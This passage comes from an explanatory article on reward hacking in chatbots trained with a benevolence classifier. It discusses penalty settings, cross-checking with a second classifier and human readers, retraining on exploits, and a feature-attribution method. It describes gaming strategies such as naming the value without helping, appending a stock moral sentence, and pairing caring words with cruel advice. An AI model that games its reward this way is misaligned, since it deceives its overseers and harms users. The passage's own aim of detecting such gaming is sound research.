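| 1 | 16% | 2% | 82% | 0.16 |
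| 0.5 | 24% | 5% | 71% | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 17% | 41% | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 76% | 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.95 |

With a moderate penalty (β = 0.25), sincere replies are four times as common as before training, and they still outnumber those that only name the value. With a weaker penalty, the replies that only name the value outnumber the sincere ones. But the average score in the table keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so a designer who chose β by the score alone would choose the worst setting. To find the best one, the designer needs some other measure of sincerity.

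The penalty works best against replies that the original bot almost never gave, such as a string of repeated keywords, and badly against exploits that were already common. Suppose the original bot ended one reply in 20 with the sentence about looking after one another, and the trained bot always does. With β = 0.1, the penalty for adding the sentence is 0.3, so the bot still gains if the sentence raises the classifier's score by more than that. Beigi and colleagues also point out that such penalties restrict useful changes and often make training less effective, as the first rows of the table show.

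### A second classifier and human readers

A growing gap between the scores of the training classifier and a second one that isn't used in training can warn the designer that the first overrates some replies. Suppose both detect 60% of sincere replies, but the first detects 95% of replies that merely name the value and the second only 40%. As the bot moves from an even mix of the two kinds of reply to only naming the value, the first classifier's score rises from 0.775 to 0.95, while the second's falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

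The check fails if the two classifiers make the same mistakes. If the second also learned from ValueNet and detects the value in 90% of the replies that name it, its score rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and seems to confirm the improvement. Even classifiers with different designs may share such errors if they learned from the same labels. A classifier trained on different texts labeled by different annotators, such as the ValuesML data, would be a better choice, although nobody has shown that it works on chatbot replies. The second classifier also gradually becomes less independent if developers use it to choose between many training runs.

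Designers could instead reward the bot with several classifiers, for example by using the lowest score. This removes exploits that fool only some of them. Beigi and colleagues note that combining reward models takes a lot of compute for large language models, since each model has to score every reply, and it doesn't fix mistakes that all the classifiers share.

Human readers can catch exploits that every classifier misses. Someone who reads the reply about the locks will see at once that it isn't benevolent. The readers shouldn't know the classifier's score or which bot wrote the reply, because either could influence their judgment.

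The question judges are asked also matters. Li and colleagues' judges preferred GPT-5.4 to people on how clear the values were, but preferred people on focus. A bot that names benevolence in every reply would probably also do well on clarity. Designers could instead ask judges what would happen to the flatmate if the user followed the advice.

Small changes take many ratings to detect. Suppose sincere replies fall from 50% to 40%. Even if readers always recognised sincerity, a designer would need ratings of about 385 replies from each version of the bot for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If readers were right only 80% of the time, the measured fall would be only 6 points, and the designer would need about 1,080 replies from each version. Designers can collect that many ratings a few times during training, but not after every update. Readers may also overlook a habit visible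 only across many conversations, such as ending each one with the same moral sentence, because a single instance looks harmless.

### Training the classifier on known exploits

Developers can also retrain the classifier on examples of gaming. They could write replies that name benevolence without offering any help and label them 0, and replies that follow a caring phrase with cruel advice and label them −1. It is just as important to include sincere replies that contain no benevolence words. In the toy example, naming the value stops being the better strategy once sincere replies score higher than replies that only name it. Retraining can achieve this by lowering the scores of the empty replies or raising those of the sincere ones.

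This catches the exploits that the developers thought of. If the classifier now detects the value in only 30% of replies that name it but in 80% of replies with an added moral sentence, the bot can switch to adding the sentence. Developers can then collect the new replies and retrain the classifier on them, but people have to label them, because the classifier itself would mark the successful exploits as benevolent. Each round removes a known weakness. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can settle on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

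Retraining can also overcorrect. If most of the examples with the word "kind" are fakes, the classifier may learn to penalize the word, and a bot that tells the user "it was kind of you to cover his share last month" would lose reward. Matched pairs reduce this risk. For example, two replies could both begin with "I care about your flatmate", but one offers to draft a message to the landlord and the other recommends new locks. Since the opening is the same, the classifier has to use the advice to distinguish them.

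Beigi and colleagues' method looks for the exploited features inside the reward. It compares replies from before and after training, builds a model of the reward that would explain the difference, and splits that model into many small features. It then checks which features add unusually large amounts to the scores of replies that people have identified as gaming. Suppose a feature for warm vocabulary adds an average of 0.10 to the scores of ordinary replies, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it adds 0.30 to the score of a gamed reply, it is four standard deviations above average, and the method flags anything above two. Developers can leave the flagged features out of the reward or subtract them from it.

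Beigi and colleagues tested the method on problems such as excessive length and needless refusals. The flagged features identified gamed replies with a precision above 90%, and the models' other abilities stayed within 3% of their original level. Nobody has tried the method on a value classifier, where it could be harder to apply. Needless length is nearly always a fault, but sincere replies also use warm vocabulary, so subtracting that feature would penalise them.
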